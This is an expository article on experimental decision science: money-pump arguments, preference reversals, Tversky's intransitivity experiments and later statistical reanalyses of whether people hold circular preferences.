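The money-pump argument concerns how people should choose. It is no evidence of how they do choose. If it succeeds, people who have circular preferences are irrational, but there may be many such people. Nor can we infer that people have transitive preferences because we rarely see anyone lose money to a pump. An exploiter would have to know the person's preferences, have the right goods to trade and keep coming back, and his victim would have to go along with it. (Economists also use an imaginary pump to measure how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are, as a later section explains.)

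Experimenters have tried to money-pump real people, mostly by using an inconsistency called preference reversal, in which a person chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) studied 261 male undergraduates in three experiments. The two bets in each pair had similar average winnings, but one gave a high chance of a modest prize and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately.

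In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 (73 percent) reversed in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay to buy a bet. Buying prices were lower, and reversals were less common. In the third, 14 students played for real money, and reversals still occurred.

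Lichtenstein interviewed one student about two bets with prizes in points. The student had chosen Bet B over Bet A in all three comparisons and had priced each bet three times.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| **Bet B** | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

On average, Bet A pays about 385 points and Bet B about 386. He priced A well above its average each time. His price for B was also generous, since B pays at most 400 points. But when he could choose between them, he took B.

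In the lecture slides *Preference Reversal*, Gray explains how to exploit someone like this in three trades. Using the student's third set of prices, an exploiter sells him A for 550 points, lets him swap A for B, which he prefers, and buys B back for 400. The student ends up with no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained preference reversals by how people work out their answers. When someone prices a bet, she starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the chance of losing, but not by enough, so a bet with a large prize gets a high price. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. They added that one need not call the behaviour irrational, but thought it cast doubt on expected utility as a description of what people do.

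They later repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who were used to risking their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that these gamblers also reversed their preferences, including on bets that lose money on average.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the result came from a flaw in the psychologists' method. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, such as weak incentives, subjects' suspicion of psychologists, and confusion, and designed experiments to exclude most of them. Some students got a fixed fee, while others could win money on six pairs of bets.

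To encourage honest prices, they used a procedure from 1964. The student names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise she plays it. If her price is too high, she may miss an offer she would have liked, and if it is too low, she may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to her.

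Real money did not remove the reversals. When students on a fixed fee chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56 percent of the time. Among students who could win money, the figure was 70 percent. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was much rarer. Students who could win money did this in about 13 percent of the cases where they chose the riskier bet. Random mistakes alone would not easily explain such a large difference.

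### How many reversals are cycles?

If each price is exactly what the bet is worth to the person, a reversal implies a cycle. The student in the interview would be indifferent between A and 550 points, prefer 550 points to 400, be indifferent between 400 points and B, and prefer B to A. But he might have transitive preferences and be bad at pricing bets.

Charles Holt (1986), and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (1987), showed that Grether and Plott's procedure may fail to draw out honest prices from people who violate independence. The procedure makes the result depend on chance, so naming a price is itself a choice between complicated lotteries. Someone whose preferences are complete and transitive but don't follow expected utility could therefore appear to reverse them.

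Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). When they used real payments, a subject played either the bet she had chosen from a pair or the one she had priced higher. Only the order of her prices affected which bet she played, so this scheme did not depend on independence in the same way.

To separate cycles from bad pricing, the experimenters also had subjects choose between each bet and a guaranteed sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier at $6. The experimenters look at whether she prefers each bet to a guaranteed $5. Four patterns are possible, and the last column shows how often each occurred among the reversals they could classify.

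| Safer bet or $5? | Riskier bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Riskier bet | Circular preferences | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | Riskier bet priced too high | 66% |
| Safer bet | Riskier bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| Safer bet | $5 | Both bets mispriced | 18% |

In the first row, she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet, which is a cycle. In the second row, her choices fit a ranking with $5 first, the safer bet second and the riskier bet third. Her mistake is pricing the riskier bet at $6 when she would rather have $5 than the bet. The third and fourth rows also fit rankings. So about nine in ten reversals did not require circular preferences, and overpricing the riskier bet alone explained about two thirds.

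The 10 percent is a share of reversals, not of people, and only a rough guide to how common cycles are. Someone who sometimes answers at random can produce the first row by accident. The method can also miss a cycle, because it tests only one sum of money for each pair of bets.

Later work partly supports the emphasis on pricing. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's choices and found that choices involved in reversals took significantly longer. They attribute their results to imprecise preferences combined with overpricing of the riskier bets. If people find two bets hard to compare, they may choose differently from one occasion to the next, and this variation can add to the effect of overpricing.

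This explanation is less certain for payments at different times. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found similar reversals when people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, then stated what each was worth in immediate cash. They again attributed the reversals mainly to pricing. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found reversals at a similar rate, even after allowing for variable and imprecise answers, but disagrees about what causes most of them.

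### Trading against subjects

In *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien carried out the previously imaginary trades with real people. Their subjects chose between bets and stated a price for each, and the experimenters then traded with them based on those answers. Anyone who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one would buy the riskier bet at that price, swap it for the safer one, and sell that at her lower price. Subjects repeated the tasks, so they could learn from their losses.

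The trading reduced the size of the reversals more clearly than their number. Subjects still often priced the riskier bet above the safer one they had chosen, but by a smaller amount, so each round of trades cost them less.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found a larger effect in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990). They simplified the tasks and put subjects whose preferences reversed through the same cycle of trades, so that each could see the loss her own answers caused. Three rounds eliminated nearly all the reversals.

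So experimenters can pump people, at least briefly, and people can learn to stop it. But did the subjects who stopped have transitive preferences all along, or did they acquire them? Their losses could have had this effect in at least three ways:

- They always preferred the safer bet and had simply overpriced the riskier one. The trades taught them to name better prices.
- They had circular preferences and gave one of them up.
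- They kept circular preferences but learned to avoid answers that an exploiter could use.

A fall in the number of reversals fits all three. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to see which answers changed. If a subject still chooses the safer bet and still prefers $5 to the riskier bet, and only her price for the riskier bet has fallen, she probably had a ranking from the start.

The available evidence mostly favours this explanation, which fits the finding that overpricing causes most reversals. In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren also traded against people who reversed, and found that these people adjusted mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bets, not by changing which bet they chose. For most of these subjects, the trades seem to have corrected overpricing rather than removed circular preferences.

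This explanation does not cover everyone. Roughly a tenth of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman classified looked like real cycles, and people who produced them might have changed their preferences after losing money. Even the subjects who only corrected their prices might misprice a different kind of bet, or start mispricing again once nobody is trading against them.

Reversals are a poor test of transitivity because they depend on prices as well as choices. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking people only to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C.

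## Tversky's experiment and the problem of inconsistent choices

By 1969 several experimenters had asked people to make such choices, and none had found clear evidence of circular preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) thought that most of them had used too many options and repeated each choice too few times. With 50 options, at most 27 percent of the possible sets of three can be cycles, even for someone whose preferences are as circular as possible. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice averages 25 percent, so the two are very hard to tell apart. With five options, the maximum is 50 percent. Tversky therefore used five lotteries and offered each pair many times. He wanted to find out whether he could reliably produce cycles, not whether preferences are transitive in general.

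### Five lotteries and a rule of thumb

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| **b** | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| **c** | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| **d** | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| **e** | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students in the experiment saw each prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc with a spinner. This made prizes easy to compare and chances hard to compare. Tversky expected some students to use a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. A student using this rule picks the gamble with the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise picks the one with the larger prize. The rule combines the car buyer's habit of looking at the most important quality first with the coffee drinker's failure to notice small differences.

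Suppose a student ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning.

- The chances for a and c differ by 2/24. He ignores this and takes a, which has the larger prize.
- The chances for c and e also differ by 2/24, so he takes c.
- The chances for a and e differ by 4/24, which he does notice, so he takes e.

He prefers a to c, c to e, and e to a. If we apply the rule to all ten pairs, each lottery beats two others and loses to two, so none of the five is best. Half of the possible sets of three lotteries form cycles, the most that five options allow.

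### What the students chose

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e. He invited back the eight who had mostly chosen the lottery with the larger prize in neighbouring pairs but had preferred e to a. They came once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times in all between each of the ten possible pairs. Tversky mixed in other lotteries so that they would not remember their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for money.

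Tversky had to repeat the choices because people do not always choose the same way. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but mistakenly picks the lower-ranked option in one choice out of ten. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices form a cycle 9 percent of the time. Tversky therefore counted a student as preferring one lottery to another only if the student chose it more than half the time. The corresponding version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that a student who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Anyone with a fixed ranking satisfies this condition if he makes mistakes no more than half the time on each pair.

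The first student chose a over c 70 percent of the time and c over e 60 percent of the time, but a over e only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles of this kind, all in the direction Tversky expected, whereas random mistakes should have produced cycles in both directions. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. One student explained that he took the higher payoff when two lotteries were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

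In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 of 36 students, then adjusted the applicants' scores to fit the differences each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20 percent expected under weak stochastic transitivity. None of the students had noticed the cycles in their choices, and a few asked to see his records.

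Tversky had chosen both the students and the options to produce cycles, so these results don't show how common cycles are elsewhere. The pattern was also less common when he changed the spacing of the lotteries. He gave 36 other students a short version of the first experiment. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original lotteries, six when he doubled the differences between the chances of winning, and eight when he made the differences between the prizes smaller.

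### Weighing every difference

The threshold rule ignores some of the information. Tversky showed that people can have cycles even if they use all of it. In his additive difference model, a person compares two options one quality at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. With two qualities, x is at least as good as y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) ≥ 0.

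Here u₁ and u₂ measure how good an option is on each quality, and φ₁ and φ₂ turn differences into advantages or disadvantages. Reversing a difference changes only the sign of the result.

Suppose a student counts each 25-cent difference in the prize as 1, but gives large differences in the chance of winning more than proportional weight. If two lotteries are k steps apart in the list, the better chance counts for 0.4k².

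| Steps apart | Advantage of the larger prize | Advantage of the better chance | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Larger prize |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Larger prize |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | Better chance |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | Better chance |

He never ignores any difference, but he makes the same choices as the student who ignores differences of up to 2/24, so his choices form the same cycles.

Cycles are impossible if both functions are straight lines. The sum is then the difference between the two options' total scores, and these scores are a utility function. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, the model guarantees transitivity only if all the functions are straight lines. With two qualities, transitivity holds if φ₁ and φ₂ have the same shape apart from a change of scale. The student's functions are a straight line and a curve, so they fail this condition. The lexicographic semiorder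 is an extreme case of the model, in which one function stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

Tversky thought people behave like this outside the laboratory too. He imagined a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems cheap next to the price of the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car, then realises he would rather have the simple one. Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. Comparing options one quality at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer, unless somebody has designed the options to exploit it.

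### How changing preferences can look like a cycle

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a person who violates weak stochastic transitivity but can always rank her options. A student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She picks whichever is nearer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Suppose each pair comes up equally often on each day.

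| Day | Her ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Total** | | **A, 2/3 of the time** | **B, 2/3 of the time** | **C, 2/3 of the time** |

Her totals look like a cycle, just as the delegates' majority votes on the budget did, although each delegate had a ranking.

Changing rankings cannot produce every possible set of choice rates, however. Write P(A, B) for the rate at which someone chooses A over B. If she always has a ranking and follows it, she prefers B to A on 1 − P(A, B) of occasions and C to B on 1 − P(B, C). On all other occasions she prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. So P(A, C) must be at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, or

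P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the inequality allows. With up to five options, choice rates fit some mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy this inequality for every set of three options, in every order.

Another adviser chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If he followed some ranking every time he chose, he would choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. But he may still have transitive preferences, because he could always rank the places A, B, C and make more mistakes when choosing between A and C than between the other pairs.

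In a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) explain that each condition assumes a different source of inconsistency. Weak stochastic transitivity fits people whose preferences stay the same but who make mistakes, while the triangle inequality fits people whose preferences change but who make no mistakes. Someone can therefore violate either condition without ever having a circular preference.

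The opposite error is possible too. Imagine a third adviser who, two thirds of the time, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest of the time has the reverse preferences. She never has a ranking, yet her choice rates are the same as the first adviser's. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of circular preferences might explain the data they analysed, but prefer rankings as the simpler explanation. The rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so some later experimenters also looked at which choices occur together or how long people take to choose.

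### Five verdicts on eight students

Tversky's statistical method was also faulty. A student who tosses a coin for every choice satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because he chooses each lottery in a pair with probability one half. But after 20 choices from each pair, one lottery will usually be slightly ahead by luck. Five lotteries form ten pairs, so if no pair is tied, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of which lottery is ahead in each pair. Only 120 of those patterns are consistent with a ranking, so his results would look circular 88 percent of the time.

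A valid test has to allow for this. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed out that the standard formula Tversky used does not work for conditions that only set limits on choice rates. They reanalysed his data with a more cautious test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

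Others have since reanalyzed the same choices. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, used Bayesian methods, and Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used both Bayesian and classical ones. The table shows how many of the eight students violated each condition according to each analysis.

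| Analysis | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 | – |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | – |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | – | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024, classical tests | 3 | 2 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024, Bayesian comparison | 6 | 3 |

(The two classical counts for the triangle inequality differ only because one student was exactly on the borderline of significance.)

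The first student's choices show how two tests of the same condition can disagree. They violate the triangle inequality for six sets of three lotteries. For a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, luck can easily move the sum by 0.15. In a classical test, the analyst finds the transitive choice rates that best fit the data and asks whether luck could explain the remaining difference. For this student it could, so Regenwetter and colleagues did not reject the triangle inequality.

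A Bayesian analyst instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaged over all the choice rates each allows. Some mixtures of rankings come close to this student's choices, but most do not. Ranyard and colleagues found that the triangle inequality gave his choices about a tenth of the probability that an unrestricted model did. His preferences could still be transitive, as the classical result showed, but that is not the best explanation of his choices.

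### Repeating the experiment

Even six of the eight students would be only a third of the 18 who took Tversky's pretest. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without a pretest, to avoid selecting people likely to have cycles. They raised the prizes to between $22.40 and $28 to allow for inflation, and added two sets of lotteries, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices.

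Only one of the 18 students significantly violated the triangle inequality, with Tversky's lotteries and the second set but not the third. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence of circular preferences. In a simulation, their test detected 77 percent of violations on average. But they drew the violations at random from all possible choice rates, including some extremely inconsistent ones, so the test could be more likely to miss mild cycles like those of Tversky's first student.

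Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reanalysed seven earlier data sets and ran a new experiment in which people sometimes had to choose under time pressure. They found that most people have transitive preferences, but that no single account of inconsistent choices fits all of them. Each person's type was largely stable across conditions.

The number of people classified as intransitive can depend as much on the models used as on the people studied. In 2010 Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they chose between similar lotteries, and classified 18 of them as intransitive using their own index. When Brown and colleagues reanalysed those choices, transitive models fitted 14 people best, models that allow cycles fitted seven best, and the evidence for the other nine was too weak to classify them. Ranyard and colleagues later compared a different set of models on the same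 data and found that 16 of the 30 violated weak stochastic transitivity.

The main difference is that Ranyard and colleagues included a simple version of Tversky's additive difference model, in which the preference for the larger prize weakens by the same amount with each extra step between two lotteries and may eventually become a preference for the better chance of winning. They compared it with a threshold model, in which the strength of preference stays the same up to some number of steps and then changes once. The table shows how well each model fits the choices of the first student in Tversky's experiment.

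| Steps apart | He took the larger prize | Additive difference model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

His choices change gradually, as the additive difference model predicts. Ranyard and colleagues analysed Tversky's data and four replications, including a 1977 study by Henry Montgomery in which people thought aloud as they chose. The next table shows, for each condition, how many people made choices that were best explained by a model that violates it.

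| Study | People | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| **Total** | **116** | **41 (35%)** | **27 (23%)** |

These are the Bayesian results. The classical ones are lower, at 29 and 16 percent. The percentages include 26 people whom Tversky and Montgomery screened out, counted as having no cycles although nobody tested them fully.

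Of the 41 people who violated weak stochastic transitivity, 31 made choices that the additive difference model explained better, and four made choices that the threshold model explained better. Neither model was clearly better for the other six. So most of these people seem to have weighed small differences instead of ignoring them. This is a problem for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. They attributed the cycles to people discarding small differences before evaluating the lotteries. The theory assumes that people then value each lottery separately, which cannot produce a cycle.

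Ranyard and colleagues also used people's choices in a pretest or a related task to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. Models with such violations best explained the choices of 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but of only five of 31 others. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the violations. Stable habits of switching between rankings could still explain them, since the first adviser would violate weak stochastic transitivity every term.

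The strongest evidence comes from the 26 people (22 percent) whose choices were best explained by a model that violates both conditions. Neither a fixed ranking with mistakes nor changing rankings without mistakes explains their choices well. Combining the two might, but circular preferences are a simpler explanation. Since Tversky designed the lotteries to produce cycles, we should expect a smaller share of people to choose this way in most everyday situations.

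How options are presented may also affect whether choices are transitive. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to give each option an overall score if they see one option at a time, and more likely to compare differences if they see one quality at a time. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that support this idea. Some participants violated transitivity even by the statistical standards that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but violations were much less common when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. To predict whether someone's choices will form a cycle, an observer may therefore need to know how the options are presented as well as what they are.

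## Later experiments on circular preferences

Tversky used lotteries to test one possible source of cycles, the way people weigh small differences. Later experimenters tested others, and some looked for better ways to tell a circular preference from a mistake.

### Regret cycles

In regret theory, large differences between what two bets would pay in the same circumstances count more than proportionally. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and there are three bets:

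| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long shot** | $15 | $0 | $0 |
| **Likely bet** | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| **Sure thing** | $6 | $6 | $6 |

All three pay $6 on average. Suppose the person squares each difference in payoff and weights it by its probability. She prefers the likely bet to the long shot, because getting $10 less on 20 tickets (100 × 0.2 = 20) outweighs getting $5 more on 40 (25 × 0.4 = 10). By the same calculation, she prefers the long shot to the sure thing (32.4 against 21.6) and the sure thing to the likely bet (14.4 against 9.6).

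In 1991 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published an experiment with choices of this kind. They found cycles, mostly in the direction regret theory predicts. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had attributed about a tenth of preference reversals to the same cycle.

Mistakes can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other, so the direction is weaker evidence than it seems. The person described earlier, who has a ranking but makes a mistake in one choice out of ten, forms a cycle in 9 percent of her sets of three choices. If she ranks the likely bet first, the long shot second and the sure thing third, one mistake between the likely bet and the sure thing produces the regret cycle, but the opposite cycle requires two mistakes. Nine in ten of her cycles therefore run in the predicted direction. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and, as Alós-Ferrer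 and colleagues recount, could explain the choices with transitive preferences and random errors.

The regret cycles may also come from how the experimenters displayed the bets. They typically used a table with a column for each group of tickets, and gave each pair of bets only as many columns as it needed. The likely bet's $10 prize fills two columns when that bet is paired with the long shot, but only one when it is paired with the sure thing. People tend to give a prize more weight when it appears in two columns, even if its total probability is the same. Starmer and Sugden described this event-splitting effect in 1993, and Steven Humphrey later offered it as an explanation of the cycles.

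Suppose someone judges bets by their average winnings, but treats every column as if it were five percentage points more likely than it is.

| Choice | Columns | Scores | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet or long shot | 3 | 7.00 and 6.75 | Likely bet |
| Long shot or sure thing | 2 | 6.75 and 6.60 | Long shot |
| Sure thing or likely bet | 2 | 6.60 and 6.50 | Sure thing |

She has the same cycle as the person who feels regret. But if the experimenter shows all three columns every time, the likely bet always scores 7.00, the sure thing 6.90 and the long shot 6.75, so her cycle disappears. The person who feels regret still has the cycle, because the extra columns don't change what that person would win or miss on any ticket.

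Most tests after 1991 have produced evidence against regret theory. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt did not find the predicted cycles in 2008. Birnbaum and Enrico Diecidue didn't find them in 2015 either, even though they used bets for which a general model that includes regret theory says cycles must occur. People may still feel regret, but it is probably not a common cause of circular choices.

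### Choosing the option more likely to win

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a puzzle that the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula published in 1959. Here are three of their lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| **Y** | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
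| **Z** | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y unless X pays £3, so it pays more with probability 2/3. Y pays more than Z unless Z pays £27, so it also pays more with probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (probability 1/3), or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3 (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), which gives a total probability of 5/9. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

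Choosing the option that is more likely to beat the other makes sense for some purposes. Butler and Pogrebna imagine a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio does best over the year. If a broker can choose between two portfolios and their only rival holds the other one, the broker should want the portfolio that is more likely to do better, regardless of the margin.

They designed ten sets of three lotteries, using the puzzle as a guide and adjusting the prizes partly by what they call informed guesswork. An eleventh set, the control, resembled the bets in older studies of preference reversal. A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose twice between the lotteries in each pair, and also picked their first and second choices from each set of three.

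The students' choices formed cycles 26.5 percent of the time in the ten sets and 6 percent of the time in the control. The first figure alone is little evidence of circular preferences, because coin tosses would be expected to produce cycles 25 percent of the time. The repeated choices are more informative. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student made the same three choices from a set both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32 percent) were cycles. For X, Y and Z above, 59 percent of all patterns were cycles, and 26 of the 100 students repeated the same cycle, compared with about three expected if all had tossed coins.

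But cycles in the opposite direction to the one the likely-winner rule predicts (Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z) outnumbered the others by 19 to 7. This is the regret direction, since Y is a sure thing, X a likely bet and Z a long shot. Butler and Pogrebna had expected the two tendencies to compete, because they had also ordered the average winnings as in studies of preference reversal. The likely-winner rule helped them find lotteries that produce cycles, but explains only a minority of those cycles.

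A small change to the prizes removed most of the effect. X's worst prize was originally £3 and Z's was £5. When Butler and Pogrebna swapped these amounts and raised Z's top prize to £30, the number of cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

The choices from all three lotteries are hard to explain by supposing that students' rankings changed. If every choice followed some ranking, anyone who chose Y from all three would also prefer it to Z. Students could then choose Y from all three no more often than they chose it over Z. But they chose Y over Z only 35.5 percent of the time, and chose it from all three 48.5 percent of the time. An observer who asked only about pairs would therefore have underestimated how often students choose Y from all three. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people who compare Y and Z alone focus on the £27, and that adding X draws their attention to the probabilities.

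### Estimating how often people make mistakes

When people make each choice only twice, it is hard to tell whether a few of them have circular preferences most of the time or many have them occasionally. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) retested the four sets of lotteries that had produced the most cycles. Students made every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions, and finished within two hours.

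He analysed their choices with a true-and-error model, in which a person's preferences stay the same within a short session but may change between sessions. If she answers the same question in two different ways within a session, exactly one answer must be a mistake. If her error rate on that question is e, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who contradicts herself 18 percent of the time therefore has an error rate of 10 percent.

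The error rate also shows what she prefers. If she truly prefers X to Y in a share p of sessions, she chooses X at the rate

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If she chooses X 66 percent of the time and e is 0.1, then p is 0.7. The model has a separate error rate for each pair of lotteries because some choices are harder than others.

Three pairs have eight possible patterns of preference, and two of them are cycles. The model estimates how often the person has each pattern, and transitivity is rejected if the model fits the data significantly worse when the frequencies of both cycles are set to zero. Repetition makes this test informative, because someone with a fixed ranking who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time shows the same cycle twice in one session only 0.7 percent of the time. Mistakes are therefore a poor explanation when a person often repeats a cycle within a session.

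Birnbaum set aside two students who answered almost at random. Of the other 22, seven had circular preferences at least part of the time. Three had the likely-winner cycle, and four had the opposite one. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was a ranking, and 13 of these usually preferred the safest lottery.

Of the three students with the likely-winner cycle, one showed it about 95 percent of the time throughout the experiment. Another showed it almost every time for two sets of lotteries but had transitive preferences in the other two, so this student cannot simply have been choosing the likelier winner. The third mostly preferred the safer lotteries at first, switched after 21 sessions, and showed the likely-winner cycle without exception in the last eight.

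That third student would have passed the older tests. In one set, the student chose X over Y 45 percent of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33 percent of the time. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality because they average the early sessions with the late ones. Averaging could also hide cycles in the rates that Tversky and others analysed.

Birnbaum estimated that students had circular preferences 14 percent of the time on average. The same model gives 44 percent for Butler and Pogrebna's students with the same four sets of lotteries. Some drop was likely, because luck probably explains part of the high rates in the sets with the most cycles in one experiment. In a follow-up with the same lotteries, 220 students each completed only two blocks of choices, and a similar analysis put the rate of circular preferences at about 3 percent.

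Long experiments might also create some of the cycles. Nearly all of Birnbaum's questions paired a safer lottery with a riskier one that paid more on average. To check attention, he included a choice between a certain $8 and a lottery that paid $10, $9 or $8. Two students took the certain $8 every time, although the lottery could never pay less. They rarely contradicted themselves on other questions, so they were not answering at random. They had probably formed a habit of picking the safer lottery without comparing the prizes. The student who switched after 21 sessions may have formed a different habit that happens to produce cycles.

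### What response times add

*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that choice rates alone cannot distinguish a large class of circular preferences from transitive preferences that vary at random. This result generalizes the problem with the advisers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also used the time people take to choose.

They assume that a person's strength of preference varies from moment to moment around an average, and that she chooses faster when her preference is stronger. They define her preference as the option favoured on average, which need not be the one she chooses more often. Suppose she prefers A with strength 1 on six occasions out of ten, and B with strength 3 on the other four. She chooses A more often, but her average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. An observer could detect this from her response times, because she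 would choose B faster.

The method therefore counts a preference for A over B as revealed only if A leads among the choices made within any deadline, however short or long. Suppose she chooses A 12 times and B 8 times. If four of her five choices within the first second are for B, then B leads at that deadline and the observer can draw no conclusion. In symbols, let p be the share of choices for A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that take at most t seconds. The condition is

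p · F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_B(t) for every t.

It works because a choice made within a given deadline is one in which the momentary preference was stronger than a certain level. If she chooses A more often than B within every deadline, then for any level, her preference for A reaches it more often than her preference for B does. Her average preference must then favour A, or at least not favour B.

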